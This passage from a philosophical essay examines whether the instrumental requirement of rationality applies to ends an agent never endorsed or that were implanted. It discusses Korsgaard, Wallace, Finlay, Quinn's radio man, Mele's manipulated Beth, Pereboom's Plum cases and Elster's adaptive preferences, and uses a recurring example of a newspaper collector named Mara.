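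These cases are easier to assess if we separate coherence from responding to reasons. Huck intends to protect Jim while judging that he ought not to, so his attitudes are incoherent. If he had turned Jim in, his attitudes would have been coherent, but he would have ignored a very strong reason. Arpaly therefore seems right that people can respond well to reasons without endorsing what moves them, even while disowning it. But Huck and Emily could each become coherent by revising a mistaken judgement, so her examples do not show that they have nothing to correct.

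David Velleman's *The Way of the Wanton* (2007) discusses people who have no conflict of this kind because they have stopped watching themselves. It treats Frankfurt's theory as an introduction to the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text. Reflecting on a desire creates some distance from it. A thirsty person who concentrates on how thirsty she is has stopped looking for a drink, at least for the moment. Second-order volitions can put people back in touch with their desires, but someone who is completely absorbed in what she is doing has no distance to overcome. In one of the *Zhuangzi*'s stories about such craftsmen, a woodworker prepares to carve by forgetting about rewards, praise, and even his own body. Velleman calls such people "higher" wantons.

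These craftsmen are not much like the wanton addict, because they acquired their skill through long practice and can still pay attention when they have to. The cook in the most famous story cuts up an ox without effort, but slows down and watches carefully when he comes to a difficult joint. *Is Zhuangzi a Wanton?* (2020) similarly proposes that the Daoist sage is both an observer and a performer. Skilled action is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that rational agents must monitor themselves as they act, but it doesn't show that they could do without the ability to reflect.

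Mara may one day date loose pages as fluently as the cook carves, and she too could stop if something seemed wrong. But the cook slows down because of a problem with the cutting. To find out whether the newspapers are worth collecting, Mara would have to stop even when the collecting was going well.

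## Whether the requirement applies only to endorsed ends

A collector like Mara can be good at pursuing an aim she has never assessed, but some philosophers doubt that rationality requires her to take the means to it. On their view, the requirement of means-end coherence applies only to ends that an agent endorses. If Mara has never endorsed her aim, she does not violate this requirement by sitting through the auction without bidding.

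In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard gave the best-known argument for tying the requirement to endorsement. She concluded that rationality cannot require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends, which would make instrumentalism incoherent.

### Korsgaard's argument

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent is subject to a requirement only if she can violate it.
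2. If an agent's end is simply whatever she in fact pursues, she cannot violate the instrumental requirement. Failing to take the means to one thing only shows that she was pursuing something else.
3. So, if there is an instrumental requirement, willing an end must be a commitment distinct from pursuing it.
4. An agent can commit herself to an end in this way only if she sees a reason to pursue it.
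5. So the instrumental requirement applies only to ends that the agent sees a reason to pursue.
6. Agents have reasons to pursue ends only if some principle other than the instrumental one directs them to those ends.
7. So the instrumental principle cannot stand alone.

Korsgaard gives the example of a woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. If her end is whatever she pursues, then at that moment her end is to get away from the ride, and walking off is an effective means to it. We can call her irrational only if she is still committed to riding while she walks away.

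Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, contrasts irrationality with a mistake, such as adding vermouth and olives to a glass of vinegar that one takes for vodka. If people always took what they recognised as the means to their ends, every failure would be a mistake of this kind. Telling a man that he ought to see a dentist would then be a prediction that he would go if he understood what the visit would do for him, rather than a recommendation.

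### Ends that only summarise behaviour

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the worry about violation with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who cannot bear disobedience. The king forbids the little prince to yawn, then orders him to yawn when he says he can't help it. When the prince becomes too frightened to yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. Asked for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody ever disobeys him, but his orders make no difference to what anyone does. A principle requiring people to take the means to whatever ends their behaviour shows them to have would likewise make no difference to what they do.

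Hubin thinks the idea that a requirement must be one we can violate needs some adjustment. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. A volunteer who refused to increase the voltage because he thought it wrong to harm an innocent person would have been following a norm against harming people, even though pressing the button would not have harmed anyone. According to Hubin, the problem with the king is instead that he fits his orders to what he expects people to do anyway. This change does not help anyone who defines ends by behaviour, because ends defined that way also fit whatever the agent does.

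But instrumentalists don't have to define ends this way. Hubin blames the doctrine of revealed preference, on which preferring one thing to another just is choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. He imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, the sauna, the swimming pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. Like Mara, who traded her way from the May issue back to the May issue, he has paid to return to where he started, but there is nothing wrong with him, since he wanted a turn in each room. If choices alone determined preferences, we could say there was nothing wrong with Mara either, whatever she traded. An instrumentalist can avoid this result by treating desires as psychological states that help cause behaviour, even though the behaviour may not satisfy them.

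Korsgaard attributes something like the doctrine of revealed preference to Hume. Hubin doubts that Hume held this view, because Hume said that people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends. That could not happen if their choices determined their ends.

This defends instrumentalism well against the charge of triviality, but it does not remove Korsgaard's demand for commitment, because failing to act on a desire is often no fault. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, describes someone who values world peace for its own sake but believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to expect him either to organise the slaughter or to stop valuing peace. If he *intended* to bring about world peace, though, something would have to change. So valuing an end, even wholeheartedly, does not make the requirement apply unless the agent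 is also committed to achieving it.

### The midnight rum buyer

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, uses cases of akrasia, or acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best, to argue that commitment does not require endorsement. In one such case, a man decides late one night to buy a bottle of rum, although he thinks he shouldn't. The first shop he drives to has closed and the second has run out, but he finds the one shop in town that sells rum at midnight.

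Wallace calls the man's skill "cleverness". He borrows the word from translations of Aristotle, where it means effectiveness in reaching bad ends, but uses it for effectiveness in reaching ends the agent himself believes to be bad. Many people show the same skill when they procrastinate.

Suppose the man were still set on getting rum and knew about the last shop, but did not intend to go there. Whatever was wrong with his decision to buy rum, he would now be making a further mistake, the same one Mara makes at the auction. The instrumental requirement therefore seems to apply to an end he rejects. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to drive to the shop. The requirement has wide scope, so he can also satisfy it by giving up on the rum.

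The rum buyer is a harder case for Wallace's view than Mara is, because he has considered whether to buy rum and decided against it, while Mara has never considered whether old newspapers are worth collecting. If the requirement applies to him, it's hard to see why Mara would be exempt just because she hasn't thought about the matter.

Korsgaard could reply that the man does see a reason to buy rum, since he expects to enjoy it, but thinks he has better reasons not to. That is probably true of most akratic people. But Wallace also describes someone in a spiteful mood who decides to burn all his roommate's books without believing it is good or justified in any way. The idea appeals to him because he is angry, but finding an idea appealing is different from accepting it. For example, on the first warm day of term, a lecturer may be struck by the thought that it would be good to go to the beach,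 without believing that the pleasure is any reason to skip his class.

A man who akratically buys rum may see something good in it, but he judges that it would be better to go without. If choosing were just accepting a judgement about what to do, he would choose to go without. He buys the rum, so his choice must involve something besides his judgement. Korsgaard has suggested that akratic people make an exception of the moment or the case. As Wallace points out, this could mean that the man decides it is all right to give in tonight, but then he is no longer acting against his own judgement. It could also mean that he knowingly breaks a principle he accepts, but then choosing to buy rum cannot consist in accepting a principle in favour of buying it.

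### Why commitment might seem to need endorsement

Korsgaard's case for connecting the two starts from the difference between what an agent does and what her desires merely cause to happen in her. She thinks an agent can claim an action as her own only if she takes her reasons for it to hold on other occasions of the same kind. Wallace agrees that an agent must be able to fail to carry out a choice, but thinks having a plan is enough to make such failure possible. The book burner would fail to carry out his resolution if he overlooked the cookbooks in the kitchen. We can therefore attribute the resolution to him and judge whether he kept to it, even though he accepts no principle that would justify the burning.

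Korsgaard also argues that someone who stays committed to an end despite temptation and weakness needs "something to say to myself about why I am doing that", and it must be a better reason than having wanted the end yesterday. The book burner can say that he has resolved to burn the books. This doesn't justify what he is doing, but Wallace sees no reason why people must be able to justify their intentions to themselves in order to carry them out.

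She also considers a "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without thinking there is anything independently good about it. She says such a person must at least think that he has given himself a reason to pursue the end by choosing it. That may be true of heroic existentialists, but the man throwing cookbooks on a bonfire need not think this, and he might readily admit that his resolution was silly.

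Wallace accepts that Korsgaard is right about long-term plans. Suppose someone believes it would be best to spend next Saturday at the office working on admissions files. It would be strange for him to say he nevertheless intends to stay home and watch the game. His judgement would lead him to hope he won't act on this intention, so he could hardly rely on it in planning his week. Intentions that go against an agent's judgement are also vulnerable to boredom. The rum buyer may keep looking after two useless shops, but the book burner will almost certainly stop if he becomes interested in a football game on television, because by then his anger will have faded.

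Completing the set of newspapers may take Mara years, so it would matter a great deal if she came to believe that she ought not to collect them. But as long as she has no view about whether she should, no contrary judgement undermines her plans.

A comparison with belief supports Wallace's position. G. E. Moore noticed that it is paradoxical to say "It's true, but I don't believe it", whereas a person can say without paradox that she really ought to do one thing but is going to do another. Believing something commits her to its truth, but intending something does not commit her to its being good. Korsgaard treats choice as the practical counterpart of belief, so this difference counts against her.

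T. M. Scanlon argues that people can be akratic in their beliefs too. His example is someone who knows that Jones only pretends to be a loyal friend, but finds Jones so warm in person that he thinks Jones can be relied on after all. Wallace answers that this person has the *thought* that Jones is reliable without believing it. A clearer case of irrational belief is parents who admit that all the evidence suggests their daughter drowned in a shipwreck, but go on believing that she is alive. Yet even they do not accept that she is dead, whereas the rum buyer accepts that staying at home would be better, not just that the evidence suggests it.

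### Wallace's explanation of the requirement

If endorsement doesn't make the requirement apply, something else about commitment must. Broome has proposed that to intend something is to be set to make a proposition true. If Mara is set to make it true that she completes her collection, and she can complete it only if she bids, she must also be set to make it true that she bids, or she will defeat the aim of her own intention.

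Wallace thinks this includes too much. To reach his eleven o'clock class, he must set off by car before half past ten, and at that time of year he can't do so without crushing the acorns in the street. It would be odd if rationality required him to intend to crush acorns. Broome can reply that Wallace must intend only the means and not the side effects, but Broome then has to explain how the two differ and what intending involves besides being set to make something true.

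Wallace's own explanation relies on belief. Someone can want global warming to stop immediately while believing that this is impossible, but nobody intends what she believes to be impossible. An agent who intends an end must therefore believe that she can achieve it. Suppose the rum buyer still intends to get his bottle but does not intend to drive to the last shop. If he is minimally aware of his own attitudes, he believes all of the following:

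- It is possible for him to buy rum tonight.
- It is possible only if he intends to drive to the last shop.
- He does not intend to drive there.

These beliefs conflict, whether or not he believes rum is worth having. He can remove the conflict by intending to drive or by giving up the intention to buy rum. This explanation also assumes less than strong cognitivism, because it requires only that the agent believe success is possible. It can therefore cover Bratman's cyclist, who has no belief about whether he will stop at the bookshop.

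Like strong cognitivism, however, it has to deal with people who are wrong about their own intentions. Wallace replies that our intentions are normally easy to know, so a moment's reflection would correct such a mistake, and it would be irrational not to correct it. He adds that someone who sincerely went on believing that he intended to drive would start to plan around it, and so come to have something very like the intention. This seems right about most everyday plans, but it is less convincing about a man who has believed for years that he intends to write a novel.

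Another difficulty concerns the belief that the man's success is possible only if he intends to drive. He presumably believes that he *will* get rum only if he intends to drive to the last shop. But he could still decide to drive there, so he can consistently believe that buying rum is possible, that it depends on his intending to drive, and that he doesn't yet intend to. These beliefs conflict only if he treats his lack of the intention as settled.

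Wallace says that what counts as possible depends on what the agent takes for granted. A helicopter might land at ten to eleven and carry a late lecturer to his class, but the lecturer sensibly ignores this possibility when planning his morning. It's unclear, though, that people should take their own intentions for granted in the same way while still deciding what to do.

So Wallace may not have fully explained why the rum buyer would be irrational. His objection to Korsgaard doesn't depend on that explanation, because it is easier to see that the man is at fault than to say why.

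### Self-awareness and wider coherence

One of the two limits Wallace states is that his account applies only to intentions the agent is aware of, or could easily become aware of. If someone had an unconscious intention to avenge an imagined childhood slight, a false belief about that intention would not be irrational, and the argument from conflicting beliefs would fail. Wallace thinks this is the right result, because it would be odd to call such a person irrational for not taking the means to her revenge.

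This limit does not exempt Mara, who knows that she is trying to complete her set. It might exempt her if the people who implanted the aim had also hidden it from her, so that she kept going to auctions without knowing why. She would then have something closer to an unconscious desire than an intention, and failing to bid would not be incoherent in Wallace's sense.

The limit matters more for a purchasing program that has an objective but no beliefs about its own aims. Such a program doesn't believe that it can complete the collection or that it lacks an intention to bid, so these beliefs can't conflict. If it ignores the last copy, it is therefore not irrational on Wallace's account. But that doesn't make it rational, since a stone has no conflicting beliefs either. Broome's explanation is less demanding because it doesn't require the agent to believe that success is possible, but the program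 would still need an intention and a belief about the means.

The other limit concerns means that are helpful but not necessary. Someone with a paper to give at a summer conference may not have to start writing tomorrow, but starting then could still be a good idea given everything else she wants to do. Wallace places such cases under a broader norm of means-end coherence, and thinks this norm probably does presuppose that the agent endorses her ends. If she goes to the cinema instead, her evening fits badly with her larger projects and values, and this poor fit is often what makes an akratic action ill-advised from the agent's own point of view.

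Mara may therefore be subject to the core requirement but not to all of the broader one. At the auction, she must either intend to bid or revise her end or her belief. It is less clear whether she should spend this weekend looking through catalogues instead of visiting her sister, because the broader requirement may give collecting no weight in that decision if she has never endorsed it.

Mara could make consistent trade-offs by ranking her options and choosing the one with the highest expected utility, so someone might object that she doesn't need endorsement even here. But the rum buyer has a ranking too, and tonight he ranks the rum first. To explain why buying it is a departure from his projects, rather than the projects being a distraction from rum, we need to say which of his ends have authority for him, and endorsement is a natural way to do that. Wallace allows that a single account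 might cover both norms if someone could explain the broader one without appealing to endorsement.

The core requirement covers more cases than it might seem to, because a means only has to be necessary given what the agent takes for granted. Stealing a neighbour's car is one way to get to work, but most people rule it out on moral grounds. Similarly, Mara could complete her set by robbing the auction house, but if she takes it as settled that she won't, she may still regard bidding as the only way.

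### Finlay's dilemma

When someone knowingly refuses to take a step that she thinks her end requires, we wonder whether she really has the end. Wallace sees this as a sign that the requirement comes from constraints on belief, which are difficult to violate deliberately. Finlay argues that nobody can violate the requirement at all, and that there is therefore no such requirement.

He begins with two conditions on any command of reason: people must be able to violate it, and it must be evidently reasonable to expect them to comply with it. He argues that the instrumental norms people can violate are unreasonable. A narrow-scope norm could require a man to steal a sapphire ring because he intends to give his wife one and has no other way to get it. Another norm might require people to keep their past resolutions until they consciously retract them. A father who resolved as a child never to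 make his own children eat vegetables would then be irrational if he made his daughter eat hers.

After several revisions, Finlay arrives at a norm close to the wide-scope requirement. He thinks it is reasonable, but only because it is impossible to violate. On his account, to intend an end is to intend to act to bring it about, and so to intend whatever means are necessary.

Showing that the agent must intend the *particular* means she has identified takes another step. Finlay imagines turning on a light to see a kitten and avoid treading on it, knowing that this will also startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, even though he does both in a single action. He explains this by treating an intention as a disposition to direct one's deliberation towards a target. Startling the fish is not his target and does not help him reach it. But as long as he believes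 that he must turn on the light to see the kitten, his efforts to see it will necessarily be directed at turning on the light.

Finlay also reinterprets the standard examples of irrationality. A smoker who wants to quit can have one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow, so abstaining now is not a necessary means. If he has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, Finlay cannot imagine him lighting up while intending to keep that resolution. He must have abandoned the end, although he may wish he hadn't. Similarly, the woman at the roller coaster no longer seems resolved to ride once she turns away.

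Finlay in effect runs Korsgaard's argument in reverse. She assumes that there is an instrumental requirement and concludes that willing must be a commitment that makes violating it possible. Finlay concludes that there is no such requirement, because no plausible account of willing makes violation possible. He thinks that when we say someone ought to take a means, we are only judging the action in relation to some end. A person watching a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun without thinking that reason commanded it.

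Finlay's interpretation is persuasive about the smoker, because lighting a cigarette immediately breaks his resolution, but it is less persuasive when the means comes long before the end. Suppose Mara knows that she must post a registration form by Friday to bid at a sale next month, but she dreads the form and has no intention of posting it. Yet all week she puts money aside for the sale, turns down other invitations for that day and studies the catalogue. On Finlay's view, she no longer intends to buy anything there, but the intention still seems to direct most of what she does. It is more natural to say that she has the intention but that it fails to guide her in one respect.

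Finlay recognises that people can overlook their standing intentions when they are upset. He suggests that such lapses may be failures of memory, or that the person does not really have the intention at that moment. But Mara has not forgotten the form, and the only evidence that she has lost the intention is the failure we are trying to explain.

Even if Finlay is right, his view doesn't support limiting the requirement to endorsed ends. On his view, there is no such requirement for any end, and people inevitably take the means they believe necessary to their ends, whether they endorse those ends or reject them.

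### An agent who always failed

Korsgaard's other argument ties being an agent to following through on one's ends. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she imagines always letting herself "be derailed by difficulty or dread or dullness". Her desire for the end and the desires that draw her away from it would each take control in turn, and nothing would distinguish her will from these desires. Suppose Mara sets out for every auction but turns back whenever it rains or a friend calls. After a few years, we might well doubt that she ever aimed to complete the set.

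The argument is plausible, but it concerns someone who always or nearly always fails, whereas the instrumental requirement was supposed to explain what is wrong with a single lapse. If Mara has bid successfully at a hundred auctions and fails to bid at one, she is still an agent. Finlay compares the requirement, on this account, to the advice to brush one's teeth, which people can reasonably ignore on many occasions without losing their teeth.

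Finlay also asks why anyone must go on being an agent in Korsgaard's sense, given that Buddhism and some other traditions teach people to give up the idea of a self. If the answer is that people want to continue existing, the requirement depends on a desire after all. Korsgaard seems to answer that acting at all involves seeing oneself as persisting through other occasions. Finlay objects that nobody who acts could then fail to see themselves this way, so the requirement would again be impossible to violate.

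This last objection may be hasty. Someone can fail at an activity while still engaged in it, like the person in Fix's example who adds wrongly. Korsgaard could say that anyone who wills an end takes on a standard that she may sometimes fail to meet. But that reply relies on the nature of commitment, not on endorsement. An agent who persistently and skilfully pursued an end she had never endorsed would not simply act on each passing desire. To show that she was not really an agent, Korsgaard would have to assume that willing includes endorsing.

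### Whether instrumentalism is the weaker assumption

Instrumentalists often regard their view as the cautious one because it has only one principle. Critics reply that this principle lacks support. As Hubin summarizes the complaint, instrumentalism explains how reasons pass from ends to means but not where those reasons come from. If Mara has no reason to complete her collection, nothing gives her a reason to bid.

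Hubin argues that the complaint misunderstands the purpose of instrumentalism. His title describes the normativity of instrumental rationality as "groundless", but he does not consider this a defect in the theory. Instrumentalists are not alone in leaving a norm without further support. Finlay notes that rationalists often treat the requirement to take the means as a brute fact about reason, though Korsgaard resists doing so. Moreover, the complaint targets a claim about reasons. Someone who holds only that Mara's attitudes must cohere doesn't have to find a reason for her to collect newspapers that would also give her a reason to make the bid.

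But an instrumentalist cannot settle the dispute just by claiming to assume less. Thomas Schmidt has argued that instrumentalism is not the default position, and it might not be, because it claims both that we are required to take the means to our ends and that practical reason has no further requirements. Korsgaard accepts the first claim, so she disagrees with the instrumentalist about the second, which rules out every other requirement. It would be more modest to take no position on whether there are requirements on ends.

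Nihilism about practical reasons has even fewer requirements, since it holds that there are none. *Practical Nihilism* describes how Korsgaard uses this view to make two arguments against instrumentalism. She holds that any argument for moving from nihilism to instrumentalism can be adapted to support moving further, to reasons that do not depend on what we want, and that for any objection instrumentalists raise against such reasons, nihilists can raise a parallel one against instrumentalism. For example, if an instrumentalist finds it mysterious that a requirement could apply to Mara whatever she wants, a nihilist can ask how the instrumental principle could apply to her in that way.

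If Wallace's explanation succeeds, it provides an argument for the instrumental requirement, and that argument cannot be adapted in this way. It starts from conflicting beliefs about what the agent can achieve. Mara's beliefs about what is possible may conflict if she does not intend to bid, but they do not conflict just because old newspapers are worthless. An instrumentalist could therefore use the explanation to resist the extra step. This would not rule out requirements on ends, which might have some other source.

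### The premise that carries the dispute

Korsgaard's opponents accept much of her argument. Hubin and Finlay agree with her that a principle no one could violate would be idle, and Wallace agrees that the instrumental requirement applies to ends that agents have actively committed themselves to. The dispute over endorsement is about her premise that an agent can be committed to an end only if they see a reason to pursue it.

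This premise is plausible if seeing a reason means only that the end appears good in some way. Wallace accepts that people choose only what seems attractive to them at the time. But the rum buyer, the book burner, and Mara on the morning she wakes up wanting newspapers all meet this condition. A requirement that applied to every end that seemed attractive would cover many ends the agent had never endorsed, including some she rejected.

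To restrict the requirement to endorsed ends, Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that a committed agent *judges* that she has a reason. The book burner is a counterexample unless he secretly thinks he has some justification, and our only ground for attributing this thought to him is the claim itself.

The stronger claim would also not establish her conclusion that rationality requires us to have certain ends. A heroic existentialist believes that he has a reason to pursue what he has chosen, but no principle required him to choose it, and he may be wrong that choosing it gave him a reason. The instrumental requirement seems to apply to him anyway. If it does, an agent's belief that she has a reason would be enough to make the requirement apply, even if there were no ends she ought to have.

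## Implanted goals and goals the agent sees no point in

The rum buyer at least sees something good in rum. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, whom philosophers call radio man, who sees nothing good in what he does. Whenever he notices a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He is just in a state that disposes him to turn on radios, and he isn't hoping to hear music, news or any other sound.

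Quinn concluded that this state gives radio man no reason, not even a weak one, to turn on a radio, even when he would lose nothing by doing so. The state may explain why he reaches for the switch, but in Quinn's view "it does not make the act sensible".

### What radio man lacks

Quinn relied mostly on the example itself, but Smithies and Weiss try to supply an argument in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They propose a "reflective access constraint", under which an agent has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has one. They are concerned with what it makes sense to do given limited information, so someone who mistakes petrol for gin can still have a reason to drink it.

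When radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening to anything, doesn't enjoy flicking switches, and isn't helping himself or anyone else. The fact that he keeps flicking them doesn't count in favour of doing so. He would even have to watch his own behaviour to discover the disposition.

Smithies and Weiss defend the constraint by comparing radio man to an imaginary person who reliably forms true beliefs about objects he cannot consciously see. This person seems to have no reason for these beliefs unless he has evidence that he is reliable. They also think the constraint explains why akrasia is irrational. If reasons could be hidden from reflection, it might be rational to do something while rationally believing that one had no good reason to do it. The constraint doesn't require the agent to be capable of the reflection. Dr Watson may have the same evidence against Moriarty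 as Sherlock Holmes, and so the same reason to suspect him, without being able to work out that he has it.

On their account, radio man feels neither attracted to turning radios on nor averse to leaving them off. Such feelings present their objects in a positive or negative light, and people can tell this by introspection. Someone who felt drawn to turning on radios for its own sake would therefore have some reason to do it. A disposition to have such feelings is enough to give someone a reason. A person who hates tomatoes has a reason to avoid them at a salad bar even if she is too absorbed in conversation to think about how they taste.

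Quinn was unsure whether radio man's state was a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it isn't. They define a basic desire as one that a person doesn't have for any further reason, and they claim that every basic desire gives them some reason to act. In their view, only feelings of attraction or aversion, or dispositions to have them, can provide such a reason without further support. Radio man has neither, so he has no basic desire to turn on radios.

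Opponents are most likely to reject the claim that every basic desire gives a reason. Many philosophers define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to motivate action, and by that definition radio man wants the radios on. Smithies and Weiss answer that desires, as ordinarily understood, help justify action as well as cause it. But one could say that radio man has a very strange desire that justifies nothing, which would leave Quinn's conclusion about reasons intact.

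Other philosophers agree that radio man has no reason but give different explanations:

- **Quinn:** He doesn't think that turning on radios leads to anything good. Smithies and Weiss object that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about what is good.
- **Michael Smith:** He doesn't like it when radios are on. Smithies and Weiss object that people can look forward to retirement and then find it boring, and their attraction to it beforehand still gives them a reason.
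- **Value-based theories:** There is nothing good about turning on radios. As Jonathan Dancy puts it, wanting to do something silly doesn't make it less silly.

Smithies and Weiss, who reject value-based theories, have to say that a man who has an urge to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, although he has far stronger reasons not to. Many people will find it more natural to say that he has no reason to drink it.

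These explanations also differ about Mara. Quinn's implies that she has a reason to complete her set only if she sees something good in it, and she may never have thought about that. For Smithies and Weiss, it is enough that the prospect attracts her. They compare basic desires to perceptions, which are neither rational nor irrational, so it wouldn't matter that the attraction appeared overnight. But they deny that a desire gives a reason when it rests on an irrational belief. If Mara wanted the newspapers only because she had woken up irrationally convinced that they were precious, her desire would give her no reason to buy them.

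### Whether radio man is coherent

Radio man acts on his beliefs rather than by reflex. Smithies and Weiss assume that he will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them with explosives. He may therefore intend to turn on a radio in the attic and believe that he will do so only if he now intends to fetch a ladder. He is means-end incoherent if he doesn't intend to fetch it. Intending to fetch it would make him coherent, although he would see no more point in turning on the radio than before.

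But he is subject to fewer demands than Mara. Quinn describes a tendency to try to turn on the radios he sees, and a tendency to form intentions is not itself an intention. Radio man may know that he would find more radios in a bigger city, but he is under no rational pressure to move there, because he has never intended to turn on as many as possible. Mara intends to complete a collection, so she has to think about next month's sale as well as today's.

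Radio man's case also gives us a reason to state the requirement in terms of intentions. If ends were the objects of desires, and Smithies and Weiss are right that he has no desire to turn on radios, then turning on a radio would not be one of his ends, and he could not fail to take the means to it. Yet something seems wrong with him if he still intends to turn on the radio in the attic but won't intend to fetch the ladder he thinks he needs.

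### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from 1995, concerns someone who has what radio man lacks. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented but values many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and fully supports her new life when she reflects on it.

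Beth's attitudes fit together as well as Ann's do. She also has good reasons to do philosophy, whether these depend on what she wants or on the value of the work. Mele asks whether she is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself. He thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since they are now alike in every other relevant way, he concludes that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have her values.

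Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* sets out the condition that Mele draws from such cases. A value is "practically unsheddable" if the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Mele counts such a value as compelled, and therefore not authentically hers, unless she herself arranged to be unable to shed it, for example by hiring a hypnotist to give her an unshakeable love of exercise.

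On this view, Mara's aim isn't compelled if she can use her other values to assess the collection and give it up. The people who implanted the aim bypassed her judgement but left those values alone. Beth would find this harder because the brainwashers removed the values that might have led her to object. Michael McKenna marks this difference by calling manipulation "local" if it affects an agent's actions only in certain circumstances, and "global" if it affects so many of her beliefs or values that it alters her decision-making as a whole.

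### Views on which only the present matters

On Frankfurt's structural account, autonomy depends only on how an agent's present attitudes are related to one another. He accepts that circumstances beyond our control shape us and can change us radically, but he thinks that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On his view, a manipulator could create a morally free agent. So if Beth wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her love of philosophy, she is free and responsible in pursuing it.

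Frankfurt's treatment of responsibility also focuses on what actually moves a person. Greenspan discusses his case of a man with a "dormant addiction", who doesn't know he is addicted and takes a drug because he wants its effects. He would have taken it even without the addiction. Because the addiction plays no part in what happens, the man is responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have avoided it. A historical theorist can accept this and still distinguish Beth's case, since she works all weekend because of the dean's brainwashers.

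Most people find it hard to believe that Beth governs herself the morning after the brainwashing. This may be partly because the dean has wronged her, which would be true even if she were now responsible for everything she does. But if she neglected a sick friend that weekend to finish a paper, it would seem unfair to blame her as we would blame Ann for the same thing. This suggests that her history also affects how responsible she is.

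The case is less clear if Beth is still neglecting her friends ten years later. By then she has had many chances to think about how she lives, so her excuse is weaker if she could have changed and didn't. But if she still can't shed the values, then on Mele's view her excuse is as strong as it was at the start.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that determinism is incompatible with responsibility. In each of four cases, a man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. He isn't acting on an irresistible desire, he has the attitudes that structural views require, and he can sometimes restrain his selfishness for moral reasons. The cases differ in what makes him decide to kill:

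1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning directly when he makes the decision.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, which in these circumstances leads him to kill.
3. His household and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, but earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

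Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists control him directly, and he finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. For instance, if neuroscientists programmed Plum, it seems irrelevant whether they did it a few seconds before the killing or forty years earlier. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

*Artificial Moral Agency*, a 2023 thesis by Zacharus Gudmunsen, explains how philosophers who think determinism is compatible with responsibility have replied. Frankfurt and Gary Watson accept that an agent can be responsible even if others manipulated or designed him, provided that he has the right psychology now. Watson argues that it is hard to see why control by another person's purposes should undermine freedom if control by natural causes doesn't. John Martin Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists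 interfere with his adult reasoning, because the process that leads to the killing isn't his own. But when they program him at the start of his life, that process can still be his, since he has never had another.

Fischer's distinction doesn't depend on how much time has passed. But time can matter too, since a man who has reasoned selfishly for forty years has had many opportunities to notice it and change. Pereboom would answer that determinism had already settled what Plum would do with each opportunity. The two sides already disagreed about whether these still count as opportunities, so the four cases may not move someone who started with a firm view.

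### Elster's fox

Mele and Frankfurt disagree about autonomy and responsibility, but both can accept that Beth is rational in the thin sense. Elster's broad theory, however, makes autonomous desires a condition of rationality itself. His main example comes from the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Taken literally, the fox changes his belief about how the grapes taste, but Elster was more interested in a change of preference, in which the fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them.

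Under the thin theory, the fox is not irrational afterwards, because he prefers to go without grapes and does so. Elster objects to how the fox came to this preference, since frustration changed his desires without his noticing. Elster called the result an "adaptive preference" and contrasted it with deliberate "character planning", in which someone trains herself to want what she can get. The fox and the planner may end up equally content, but only the planner has shaped her own desires.

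The distinction matters for policy because if a government excludes people from a good and they stop wanting it, policymakers who count only satisfied preferences will record no loss. One way to detect an adaptive preference is to ask whether the fox would want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch. By contrast, someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has a preference based on experience, which needn't reverse when a flat in the city becomes available.

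The broad theory is harder to apply to Mara. She didn't adapt to frustration, since she had no previous interest in old newspapers. Elster admitted that he couldn't define autonomous desires satisfactorily. He treated them roughly as the desires left after excluding those with a recognisably faulty origin. An aim that strangers installed during the night would presumably have such an origin, but a list of faulty origins doesn't explain what makes them faulty.

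Elster's comparison between the condition on desires and a condition on beliefs is only partly helpful. Wishful thinking is a bad way to form beliefs because it doesn't follow the evidence. If desires could be correct or incorrect, an implanted desire might be faulty for a similar reason. But then the broad theory would depend on a theory of which ends are good, which Elster wanted to avoid. If desires can't be correct or incorrect, as Hume thought, we need another explanation of why it is irrational to have acquired one in the wrong way.

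Someone who discovers that a belief came from wishful thinking can check the evidence and then keep or drop the belief. If the origin of Mara's aim makes her irrational, it is unclear what she could do to become rational, because she can't change where the aim came from. If she investigates the newspapers, learns that they are the only record of a vanished town, and keeps collecting them for that reason, it seems wrong to still call her irrational because of what happened that night. Her aim's history may matter to rationality mainly because discovering it would give her a reason to reconsider the aim. On that view, she would be at fault if she learned about the intruders and refused to reconsider, but not merely because they had come.

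### Bypassing the agent's judgement

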